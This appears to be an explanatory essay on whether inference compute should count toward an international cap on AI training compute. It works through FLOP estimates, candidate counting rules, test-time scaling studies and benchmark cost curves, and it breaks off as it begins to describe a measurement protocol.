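# Whether inference compute should count toward a cap on AI training

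## Training caps, inference compute and the choice to be made

An AI model uses computing power in two stages. In training, a developer produces the model. In inference, the developer or someone else runs it to get answers. Both stages use the same kinds of chip, and both are measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication or an addition. "Compute" means the total number of these operations.

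A training cap is a hard limit on the compute anyone may use to produce a model. So far such caps have only been proposed. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Training is an obvious thing to limit because it is a large, planned expense that comes before anyone uses the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, adds that outsiders can check the amount of compute from chip use without seeing a developer's secrets, and that bigger training runs have generally produced more capable models. It also concedes that the link between training compute and capability has weakened, partly because newer models gain from extra compute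 during inference.

Existing legal thresholds also refer to training compute. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers may exceed this threshold, but doing so brings extra duties. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that neither this threshold nor its British and (since revoked) American counterparts attach any obligation to inference.

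An agreement that turned such a threshold into a cap would have to say what happens to inference, if only by staying silent.

### What each stage does

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with some input. Text enters and leaves as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. In training, the model predicts each next token in a passage, which is the forward pass. The training software then calculates how much each parameter contributed to the errors, which is the backward pass, and adjusts it slightly. After trillions of tokens, the parameters hold what the model has learned.

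Inference uses only the forward pass. The model takes in a user's text and generates one token at a time, adding each to the text before generating the next, until the answer is complete. The model's parameters do not change.

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published by the research group Forethought in 2025, divides the usual life of a model into pre-training, post-training and deployment. In pre-training, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, the developer shapes its behaviour, for instance by rewarding good answers. Both stages alter the model's parameters, so both fall under a training cap. Deployment does not alter them, so the compute used to run the finished model does not count towards the cap, however many tokens it writes.

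That freedom matters because developers can often raise a model's performance by spending more inference compute on a single task (test-time scaling), which can make up for some of the training that a cap forbids. The exchange rate between training and inference is the amount of extra inference that gives the same gain as a tenfold increase in training. A cap on training also doesn't take away any chips, so developers can use the hardware barred from a bigger training run to run more copies of the model they already have, or to run each copy longer.

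Forethought's essay explains why it is hard to extend a training cap to cover inference. A model has one training total, which stays the same whoever uses it, but its inference compute varies with the user and the question. Some of that inference is internal, when a developer runs the model for its own research, and some is external, when customers use it. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run them, much of the inference happens on machines that the developer never sees. For a similar reason, Erben and colleagues leave inference after release out of thresholds aimed at developers, though they allow that a combined measure could be useful in some settings.

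Developers often have a finished model write text and then train the next model on it. Generating the text is technically inference, but it contributes to training. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) counts this as training compute if the resulting data are not publicly accessible. The count includes discarded drafts, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100. Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable data of this kind, because a developer could buy the same data from outside and because the compute used per sample kept depends on how strictly the developer filters. They would count only outputs tied to the current state of the model in training, as in reinforcement learning.

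Under the Commission's convention, training compute includes the inference used to make a model's private training data, and inference compute means running a finished model for any other purpose. Either convention may be good enough for a threshold that only triggers duties. For a hard cap, the Commission's looks safer, because the alternative would let a developer move a good deal of work outside the cap by doing it during data generation, before the training run.

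### Estimating the compute behind an answer

For every token it writes, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter in use, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* (2026) explains. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI.) That gives a formula short enough to do in one's head:

FLOP per answer ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens in the answer

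The word "active" is needed because many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any given token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. OpenAI has not published the number of active parameters in GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT in early 2025. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* assumed 100 billion, a deliberately high guess, which gives 200 billion FLOP per token.

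The matching formula for training compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so each training token takes three times as much as a generated one. Erben and colleagues tested the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. That is close enough for most purposes, although the formula's accuracy depends on training texts being fairly short.

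### An example with fixed numbers

Suppose an agreement caps training at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the roughly 10^26 FLOP that recent frontier models have taken, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). A developer trains a model with 10^11 (100 billion) active parameters, using all the compute the cap allows, and offers it to the public as a service. The service gives a billion answers a day. An ordinary answer has 10,000 tokens, most of them reasoning that the user may never read.

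| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training cap | fixed by the agreement | 10^25 FLOP |
| One token | 2 × 10^11 parameters | 2 × 10^11 FLOP |
| One ordinary answer | 10,000 tokens | 2 × 10^15 FLOP |
| The service, per day | 10^9 answers | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| The service, per year | 365 days | 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP |

It would take five billion answers to use as much compute as the cap allows. The service as a whole, however, uses as much compute as the entire training run every five days, or 73 times as much in a year.

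With the same numbers, the convention on synthetic data can change the compute counted by a fifth of the cap. If the developer has a model of this size generate 10^13 tokens and then trains on the best tenth, generating them takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, while training on the tokens it keeps takes only 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The size of the service is realistic. A billion answers a day of 10,000 tokens each comes to about 116 million tokens a second, and Epoch AI puts Google's output at around 130 million a second, assuming eight tokens are read for each one written. The answer length is more debatable. Epoch AI's energy estimate used 500 tokens for a typical ChatGPT reply, or 10^14 FLOP, and Ostrovsky gives the same order of magnitude for a chatbot response in 2026. Ten thousand tokens suits a model that reasons at length or carries out many-step tasks as an agent. With 500-token answers, the service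 would take 100 days to match its training run, instead of five.

These figures rest on two simplifications. The first is that they leave out the compute used to read the input. Every token a model reads passes through its parameters too, and the model also has to relate it to the tokens before it, a step called attention that takes steeply more compute as the text gets longer. This hardly matters for a short typed question. But Epoch AI estimated that the energy used for a 500-token reply rises from about 0.3 watt-hours to 2.5 when the user supplies 10,000 tokens of input, and to almost 40 with 100,000. The agent in the example would use at least nine times the compute in the table if it read 80,000 tokens before writing its 10,000. Services can save some of this compute by processing a long document once and reusing the work for the rest of the conversation, but the table still underestimates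 the compute agents use, possibly by a lot.

The second simplification is to assume that chips always run at top speed. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The example service needs about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or some 23,000 H100-equivalents, meaning any mix of chips with the combined computing power of that many H100s. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and Epoch AI's energy estimate put typical use during inference at 10% of the maximum, with training often at 30 to 50%. At 10%, the service needs about 234,000 chips. The FLOP in the table stay the same, but an inspector who multiplied chip-hours by the chips' top speed would overestimate them tenfold.

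That stock of chips also gives an idea of how little of a large company's hardware the cap would occupy. At 40% of their maximum performance, and with good enough connections between them, 234,000 H100s could complete the whole 10^25 FLOP training run in about 30 hours and be free for inference for the rest of the year.

### Four candidate rules

A drafter has four main ways of dealing with this, and they differ mostly in what somebody would have to count:

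1. Leave inference uncounted, and set the training cap lower to allow for what extra inference can add.
2. Count training and inference in a single total and apply one cap to the sum, an approach that the physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed in one version.
3. Limit the compute behind each output (a per-answer limit) or the FLOP/s of each running system (a rate limit).
4. Give each company or state an aggregate inference budget, a cap on all the inference compute it uses in a given period.

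## Deciding which danger the limit is for

The four rules count different things, and a number that tracks one kind of harm can miss another altogether. Under a training cap, extra inference could be dangerous in three ways:

- Someone spends so much compute on a single problem that a permitted model performs like a forbidden one.
- A company or state runs so many copies of a permitted model that their combined work matters, even if no single answer is remarkable.
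- A developer uses the permitted model to build a better one, by having it do AI research or write training data.

If the danger comes from using a lot of compute on a single hard problem, regulators should track compute per answer, because it can't be seen in the totals. An ordinary answer from the example service takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP. A million times as much is 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is a thousandth of what the service uses in a day and 0.02% of the training cap. Toby Ord made the same point in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that runs a podcast. An inspector would notice if a company gave every user a millionfold increase, but in the totals, a single answer on that scale looks the same as a million ordinary ones.

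If the danger is large numbers of copies, the quantity to limit is the total FLOP/s of all the chips involved. A per-answer limit would not limit that total, since the service could grow a hundredfold with every answer still 10,000 tokens long. Counting copies would work less well than measuring FLOP/s, because an operator can run fewer copies at higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 projection of one leading company's hardware, has 1,000 purpose-built chips running either 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350.

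The amount of compute used isn't enough to tell whether it went toward building a better model. A thousand answers that help a customer debug a website may take the same FLOP, at the same speed, as a thousand that help an AI developer debug its next training run. They differ only in their use, so a rule meant to limit work on better models has to classify the work as well as measure its compute.

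### What follows when inference grows and training does not

Discussion of this question usually starts with Ord's February 2025 essay for Forethought, which Ord reworked that October as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Both versions assume that bigger training runs were bringing smaller gains, perhaps because developers were short of good text, and that developers would therefore scale inference instead. This forecast looks doubtful, at least for training as a whole, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that training compute has continued to rise. But a legal cap on training would stop training from growing while inference continued to grow, so the argument may apply better under a treaty than it did to the market of 2025.

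Ord then distinguishes between extra inference at deployment and during training. At deployment, the extra compute is used to answer a user's request, and somebody pays for it again with every request. During training, the developer runs a model at length and trains on the results, paying for that inference once.

With inference at deployment, the number of copies falls. If each task takes 100 times the compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. (Ord notes that one can equally think of the same number of copies working at a hundredth of the speed.)

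The cost of each use rises for the same reason. Making a training run ten times larger also makes the model more expensive to run, but only by about three times, because developers usually split the increase between more parameters and more data. In the interview, Ord imagined a system two generations beyond GPT-4, with each generation taking 100 times the compute of the last. Reaching that level through inference alone would take 10,000 times the compute per use, so a system that might have cost a dollar an hour would cost $10,000 an hour. He thinks this would make the arrival of the first human-level systems less disruptive. Companies would immediately deploy systems that cost a dollar an hour and spend the profits on more chips, but at $10,000 an hour, researchers could study the systems and governments could see them demonstrated before they replaced many workers.

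Stolen and open weights also matter less on this argument. Someone who steals or downloads a model's weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference, which by then is most of the total cost. The October report adds an exception that is not in the February essay. Someone who wants only a few tasks done well, such as getting the information needed for a chemical or biological weapon, can afford heavy inference on those tasks, and more of the models already in circulation would then be good enough. A per-answer limit would target this person, who is also among the least likely to obey it.

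A model trained with less compute than a threshold allows can perform like one trained above it if it uses more inference. In Ord's illustration, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, assuming that a tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. Developers can also stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of an existing one. Ansari points out that only scaling inference takes no extra training compute, so counting training compute more carefully would not catch it.

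Ord softened his verdict on training thresholds between the two versions. In February, he wrote that rapid scaling at deployment would "derail the current paradigm" of governance by these thresholds. In October, he wrote that it would "potentially undermine" such measures. He also changed "breaking" to "complicate" in a section heading and added "somewhat" to the claim about stolen weights. Ord gives two reasons for keeping thresholds. Models with large training runs also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be the ones that used the most compute. And current methods of scaling inference often reach a plateau, beyond which more compute does not help.

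The advice changed less. Both versions suggest a second, lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, and the October report adds that regulators should consider heavy inference when they assess a model's risks.

The milder verdict seems right for a threshold, but only half of it carries over to a cap. A threshold picks out the models that deserve a closer look, which works as long as the models with the most training remain the most capable. Under a cap there are no larger models to compare with, and nobody is obliged to look more closely at a model that complies. A cap therefore has to be judged by how capable a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can become in absolute terms. The plateaus are still reassuring on that point while they last, but Ord noted that companies were pushing them back quickly, with OpenAI's o3 able to make use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's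 smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

### How many copies the chips could run

Suppose the example developer spreads its 10^25 FLOP over 100 days. The number of copies it could run on the same chips afterwards takes three steps to work out:

1. A hundred days is 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, so the chips deliver 10^25 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6), or about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s.
2. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second, at 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, needs 10^13 FLOP/s.
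3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 116,000 copies.

This assumes that the chips are as busy during inference as they were during training. If they reach 40% of their top speed in training and 10% in inference, the number of copies falls to about 29,000. If each copy also makes 100 attempts at every step and keeps the best, it needs 100 times the compute, and the number falls to about 290.

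The same division works for larger stocks of chips. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI chips at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

| Hardware | FLOP/s delivered | Ordinary copies | Copies needing 100 times the compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips from the 100-day run, as busy as in training | 1.2 × 10^18 | 116,000 | 1,160 |
| The same chips, a quarter as busy | 2.9 × 10^17 | 29,000 | 290 |
| The example service | 2.3 × 10^19 | 2.3 million | 23,000 |
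| All the world's AI chips, at 10% of top speed | 1.7 × 10^21 | 170 million | 1.7 million |

The service already has 20 times the computing power of the training run, so the cap does little to limit the number of copies.

These counts assume copies that read very little. Epoch AI modelled the Nvidia chips of the newest generation sold by the end of 2025, running a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The chips could write 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000. At 50 tokens a second per copy, that is 400 million copies with the shorter input and 10 million with the longer. For agents that keep long records of their work, input length affects the number of copies nearly as much as a hundredfold increase in thinking.

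Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, gives a rough way to convert copies of a model into human workers. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that took a person an hour, so an eight-hour day of work comes to between 800,000 and 8 million tokens. A copy writing 50 tokens a second around the clock produces 4.3 million tokens a day, or the work of between half a person and five people. On the same basis, the 116,000 copies would do the work of roughly 60,000 to 600,000 people, on tasks the model can do. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million, so the exact figure is unreliable. It also estimated that OpenAI could spend around 10^25 FLOP a day on inference, which equals the example's entire training cap every day.

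If each copy needed 100 times the compute, the former training chips would do the work of about 600 to 6,000 people. That is negligible compared with the labour force, but not compared with the number of people who do frontier AI research. Epoch AI guessed that the frontier labs had around 10,000 employees in total, not all of them researchers. So Ord's point about the compute each copy needs is a good reason to worry less about sudden mass automation, but a much weaker reason to worry less about automated AI research.

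The expense is also unlikely to last. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord's later work, the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On a hard mathematics benchmark, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million in December. At that pace, a hundredfold penalty disappears in two to three years. Growth in the world's stock of chips, at 3.3-fold a year, would take nearly four years to make up for it. Ord's more recent posts, listed in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, report that agents can do longer and longer tasks, but that the cost of those tasks may be growing even faster. The two findings are compatible because Ord's figures cover the best models at their release, while Epoch AI's follow a fixed capability as it gets cheaper.

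The cost would probably fall more slowly under a cap, because part of the decline comes from training small models to imitate larger ones, and the largest would no longer be available to imitate. But better chips and more efficient inference software, which a training cap doesn't restrict, would continue to lower the cost.

### Inference that goes into the next model

These costs don't limit inference during training, because the developer pays for it once, no matter how many customers come later. In the simplest version, the developer runs its current model at length on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and trains the next model on the best results. Ord thinks this changes little for governance, since it mainly lets ordinary training resume.

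He worries more about a loop called iterated distillation and amplification. The developer uses heavy inference to make a model perform beyond its normal level (amplification), trains a new model to give the improved answers straight away (distillation), and then repeats both steps with the new model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. Its neural network suggested moves, a search ran the network thousands of times to find better ones, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices. After 40 days and about 1,160 rounds, the program had a rating of 5,185, against 3,739 for the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Even without search, the final network reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional, because much of what had taken heavy inference at the start was now in the parameters.

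Unlike Go, however, most work has no clear winner. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord gave the literal procedure perhaps a 10% chance of working for language models, and thought something similar was more likely to work. In October he added that no lab had visibly succeeded with it, which "should give pause".

A broad definition of training compute covers most of this. Under the European Commission's convention, the inference inside the loop counts as training, so the example developer would have already used its whole 10^25 FLOP and have none left for another round. But the definition doesn't help with detection. Ord observes that the EU's threshold requires oversight only once a company puts a model on the market, so a company could complete several rounds internally without outsiders knowing. Inspectors enforcing a cap would need access to the company before release.

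AI research is harder to deal with, because no definition of training compute includes the compute a model uses to write code for its developer's engineers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better models speed up the research that produces the next model. Companies already use models heavily in their research. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured OpenAI researchers' use at the prices customers pay. Both sources measure how much agent work goes into the research, not how much faster the research goes.

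Research agents use little compute. Suppose the example developer has 1,000 researchers who each use 3.1 agent-workdays a day, and an agent-workday is eight hours of writing at 50 tokens a second. The agents would then use about 9 × 10^20 FLOP a day, less than 0.05% of what the service uses on customers. Counting the text that agents read might multiply this by nine or more, to around half a per cent. If agent use went on doubling every month, it would match customer use in about 11 months, or eight with reading included. AI 2027 forecast a higher share for 2026, with 4% of a leading company's compute going to research automation and 28% to customers. On either estimate, an aggregate budget would cripple the service long before it restricted research, unless it set a separate limit on internal use.

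The drafter then has to sort inference by purpose. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) concludes that enforcement needs a meaningful distinction between serving customers, safety research and capability research. The last two are hard to separate, and *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects most research to be a mixture of both. Serving customers can also be hard to separate from training. A developer could have an outside firm generate text with the developer's model and then buy the text back as training data, or it could train on the logs of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would have developers promise to do neither, with auditors inside the company to check. To classify an answer, an inspector therefore has to know both who paid for it and where the text went afterwards.

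## Measuring how much capability extra inference buys

The risk that a permitted model will perform like a forbidden one depends on how much a model improves when its operator uses more compute on each task. Researchers can measure this by keeping a model's parameters fixed and varying only its inference compute. In the many such tests run since 2024, the effect of extra inference has ranged from more than tripling the share of problems solved to making the model worse. Much of the difference depends on how the operator uses the compute and whether answers are easy to check.

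### Four ways to spend more

The simplest method is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. The operator raises the limit on reasoning tokens, or stops the model from finishing and prompts it to continue. All the extra compute goes into one line of reasoning, so the model can recover from an early misconception only by correcting itself, as Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*.

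A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. In repeated sampling, the operator collects many complete answers and chooses one by taking the most common, running a program that checks each one (such as unit tests for code), or having a second model score them.

Tree search chooses among solutions before they are finished. The model writes the beginnings of several solutions, a scoring model rates them, and the software extends only the best, which saves compute on hopeless attempts. But the scorer may misjudge an unfinished solution. If the search drops every branch that leads to a right answer, extending the remaining branches can't produce one.

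An agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running code or searching the web, reads the result and decides what to do next. In a team of agents, one splits a job among the others and combines their results. A single agent task can involve hundreds of model calls, each with its own long reasoning, as Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap*.

In the running example, about 2 × 10^17 FLOP is enough for a hundred ordinary answers, one answer with a million tokens of reasoning, or a team of agents that writes a million tokens in total, not counting the compute for reading. These methods can perform very differently, which is why Hariri and colleagues object to studies that report a compute budget without the method.

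### The arithmetic of repeated tries

The gains from repeated sampling follow from a short formula. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and a checker never makes a mistake. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and a perfect checker picks out the correct answers, 10 tries give a 9.6% chance of success, 100 tries give 63.4%, and 1,000 tries give 99.996%. A thousand ordinary answers from the example model take 2 × 10^18 FLOP, one five-millionth of the training cap.

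Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the operator submits the first answer that passes. Each try passes with probability a = p + (1 − p)f, and an answer that passes is right with probability p/a. The chance of submitting a right answer within n tries is (p/a) × (1 − (1 − a)^n). With p still at 1%:

| Wrong answers that pass the checker | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
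| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 60.9% | 91.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 43.5% | 50.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 6.3% | 9.2% | 9.2% |

If bad answers outnumber good ones by 99 to 1 and a checker wrongly passes one bad answer in a hundred, about half of the answers it passes will be wrong. Drawing more samples can't change that proportion.

Voting has a different limit, because as the number of tries grows, the result settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. If 1% of tries give the right answer and 5% give the same wrong one, running a thousand tries makes the wrong answer more likely to win. When a scoring model picks the answer instead, accuracy can fall as tries are added, because more answers give more chances for a wrong one to get the top score. Hariri and colleagues cite several studies in which this happened.

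The formula applies to one problem at a time, so a drafter can't put a benchmark average into it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one try each and 7.1% with 10,000. The formula would predict 86% if every problem had a 0.02% chance of being solved on each try, but a few had a reasonable chance and most had almost none. A curve of the form exp(a·k^b), with k the number of tries and a and b fitted to the data, described most of the paper's results well. On such curves, the score often rises by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in tries, over several such increases.

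Checking work partway through saves far more compute on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose a job has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, so it completes the whole job 0.6% of the time. An operator who could check only the finished job would need about 254 complete attempts to have a 78% chance of at least one success. If a test after every step lets the agent redo a failed step once, it reaches the same 78% with about 5% more compute than a single attempt. Real steps aren't independent and real tests miss some errors, but this may help explain why agents are well suited to programming, where they can run the code as they go.

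### Early experiments with a fixed model

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of using extra inference compute on 500 high-school competition problems from the MATH benchmark. A version of Google's PaLM 2 wrote many independent answers, revised its own answer repeatedly, or searched through partial solutions while a checker rated each step. The paper also sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty, by how often the model answered each one correctly in 2,048 tries, and picked the best method for each level.

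Revision tended to work better on easier questions, where the first attempt was usually close, while harder questions called for fresh attempts or a search. Matching the method to the question gave the same accuracy as plain sampling with as little as about a quarter of the compute. That saving is somewhat overstated, because it leaves out the compute used to judge each question's difficulty. On the hardest questions, extra inference brought very little benefit by any method. Snell and colleagues also had to fine-tune the model to revise and to check, since ordinary models of the time did both badly.

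Brown and colleagues tested plain sampling on a much larger scale, with up to 10,000 answers per problem. Their clearest result was on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from public code repositories. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. They found similar gains on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

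There was no automatic check for answers to ordinary mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 tries per problem and to 98.44% in 10,000. But when the researchers chose a final answer by voting or with a scoring model, accuracy rose by at most 0.91 percentage points over the same range, from 40.50% to 41.41%, because neither method could reliably pick out the right answers the model had found.

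The coding result needs care too, because the same tests selected the successful fix and graded it. A programmer with a new bug often has no such tests and would have to write them or rely on a weaker check. Sampling can't supply knowledge the model doesn't have. Models from the Pythia family, which were trained on less code, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 tries.

Later work has mostly refined these findings. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models on four sets of reasoning problems. No method was best in every case, but for each type of model the best achievable score rose with the budget. This is partly true by definition, because an operator can always leave some of a larger budget unspent. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) likewise found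 that the best method depends on the model, the checker and the difficulty of the problem.

Better checkers are also extending the range over which more sampling improves results. *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) compares voting with a method that tries to falsify individual claims within each solution. In several tests, voting levelled off or fluctuated as the number of answers grew, while the claim-checking method improved more steadily. The advantage was smaller where the model's answers already mostly agreed on the right result. The plateau on uncheckable problems therefore depends partly on how good checkers are at the time, and a training cap would do little to stop people from building better ones.

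### Where more reasoning stops helping

Many models stop reasoning on their own even when they are allowed to continue. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of six models with token limits from 1,000 to 256,000. Tight limits greatly reduced accuracy, but at the highest limit the models stopped on their own after an average of 4,844 to 18,099 tokens, depending on the model. Raising the limit further would do little for most questions, so an operator who wanted better results from these models would have to use sampling or search.

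In some cases more reasoning makes the answer worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) deliberately looked for such cases in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one task, they named two items, such as an apple and an orange, included as many as five irrelevant sentences about probabilities, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to reason for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%, but only when the researchers let the model choose its own reasoning length and then ranked its answers from shortest to longest. That method can't show that length caused the errors, since a confused model may write more. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was mostly stable, and it improved with longer reasoning when the distractions were snippets of code.

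Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that overthinking depends mostly on the model and much less on the question. Drafters shouldn't treat overthinking as a safeguard, because an operator who wants a dangerous result can shorten the reasoning if accuracy falls. The same study found that the ranking of models reverses as the token budget changes, so an inspector who compares models at a single budget may misidentify the most capable one.

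Extra inference has helped least with images. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from leading AI companies on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A plausible reason is that if a model misreads the picture at the start, all its later reasoning builds on the mistake. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in models that take both images and text. Extra tokens helped on reasoning problems but gave no improvement or did harm on perception tests.

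An agent loop seems to do somewhat better. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) compares models with and without such a loop on 387 visual tasks. With the loop, misidentified objects or people fell from 181 to 147, and misjudged sizes and distances from 137 to 105. Mistakes about lines of sight rose from 22 to 27, though with numbers that small the rise may be chance. About four fifths of the errors remained in the categories that improved.

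For a treaty, the difference in gains between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check matters more than the average gain. Programming and formal proofs are easy to check, and so is much of AI research, where an engineer can often run the new code and see whether it is faster. Attempts to break into a computer system are also easy to check, because they either work or don't. Drafters worried about these tasks should expect large gains from extra inference. They should expect smaller gains on tasks whose results take months to assess or that depend on reading the physical world correctly.

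### Score against cost for current models

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, publishes scores together with the cost of running the model at each of its reasoning settings. That gives something close to a scaling curve for commercial models whose parameters nobody outside can examine. An early case was a preview of OpenAI's o3 in late 2024. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), it scored 76% on the first version of the test at an estimated $200 a task, and 88% at $20,000. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives figures for Claude Opus 4.8 on the same version. Dividing the gain in each case by the number of tenfold increases in spending puts the different results on one scale:

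| Case | Spending per task | Score | Points per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software faults, with unit tests (Brown and colleagues) | 1 to 250 tries | 15.9% to 56% | 17 |
| Mathematics, right answer anywhere (Brown and colleagues) | 100 to 10,000 tries | 82.9% to 98.4% | 8 |
| Mathematics, vote or scoring model (Brown and colleagues) | 100 to 10,000 tries | 40.5% to 41.4% | 0.5 |
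| o3 preview, ARC-AGI-1 (*ARC-AGI-2*) | $200 to $20,000 | 76% to 88% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low to medium, ARC-AGI-1 (ARC Prize) | $0.67 to $0.91 | 88.0% to 91.5% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high to max, ARC-AGI-1 (ARC Prize) | $1.04 to $2.33 | 92.0% to 92.5% | 1.4 |

The last column is only a rough guide. The score can't pass 100%, so any model near the top gains few points, and the Opus figures rest on small changes in spending. They still show how fast returns shrink within a single model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this levelling off as typical of reasoning models.

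The high and maximum settings may differ by little more than chance. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives scores for Anthropic's next large model of 88.3% at high and 90.4% at maximum on ARC-AGI-2, and 97.5% at both on ARC-AGI-1. On the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the model solved seven at maximum that it missed at high, and two at high that it missed at maximum. If the settings were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five.

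In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with maximum reasoning than with no extra reasoning, at about half the cost. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games with no instructions, in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal. In ARC Prize's standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists a score of 35.2% for $49,791 with no extra reasoning, 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at the maximum. This is probably because a model that plans each move properly needs fewer moves, and the total cost includes every move. The reasoning setting on a commercial model is therefore a poor measure of the compute used on a task, and a rule that limited reasoning per step could increase the total compute.

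The setup mattered more than the reasoning setting. A second setup preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, but left the model's parameters the same. With it, every reasoning setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, at a cost of $17,332 to $23,457. On the games that both setups solved, the second used 49% fewer tokens. An inspector who had only the standard setup would have reported that the model could do less than two thirds of the test, when it could do nearly all of it for less money.

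### How a drafter could run the measurement

A drafter who wants a number for the treaty would have to commission a test along these lines:

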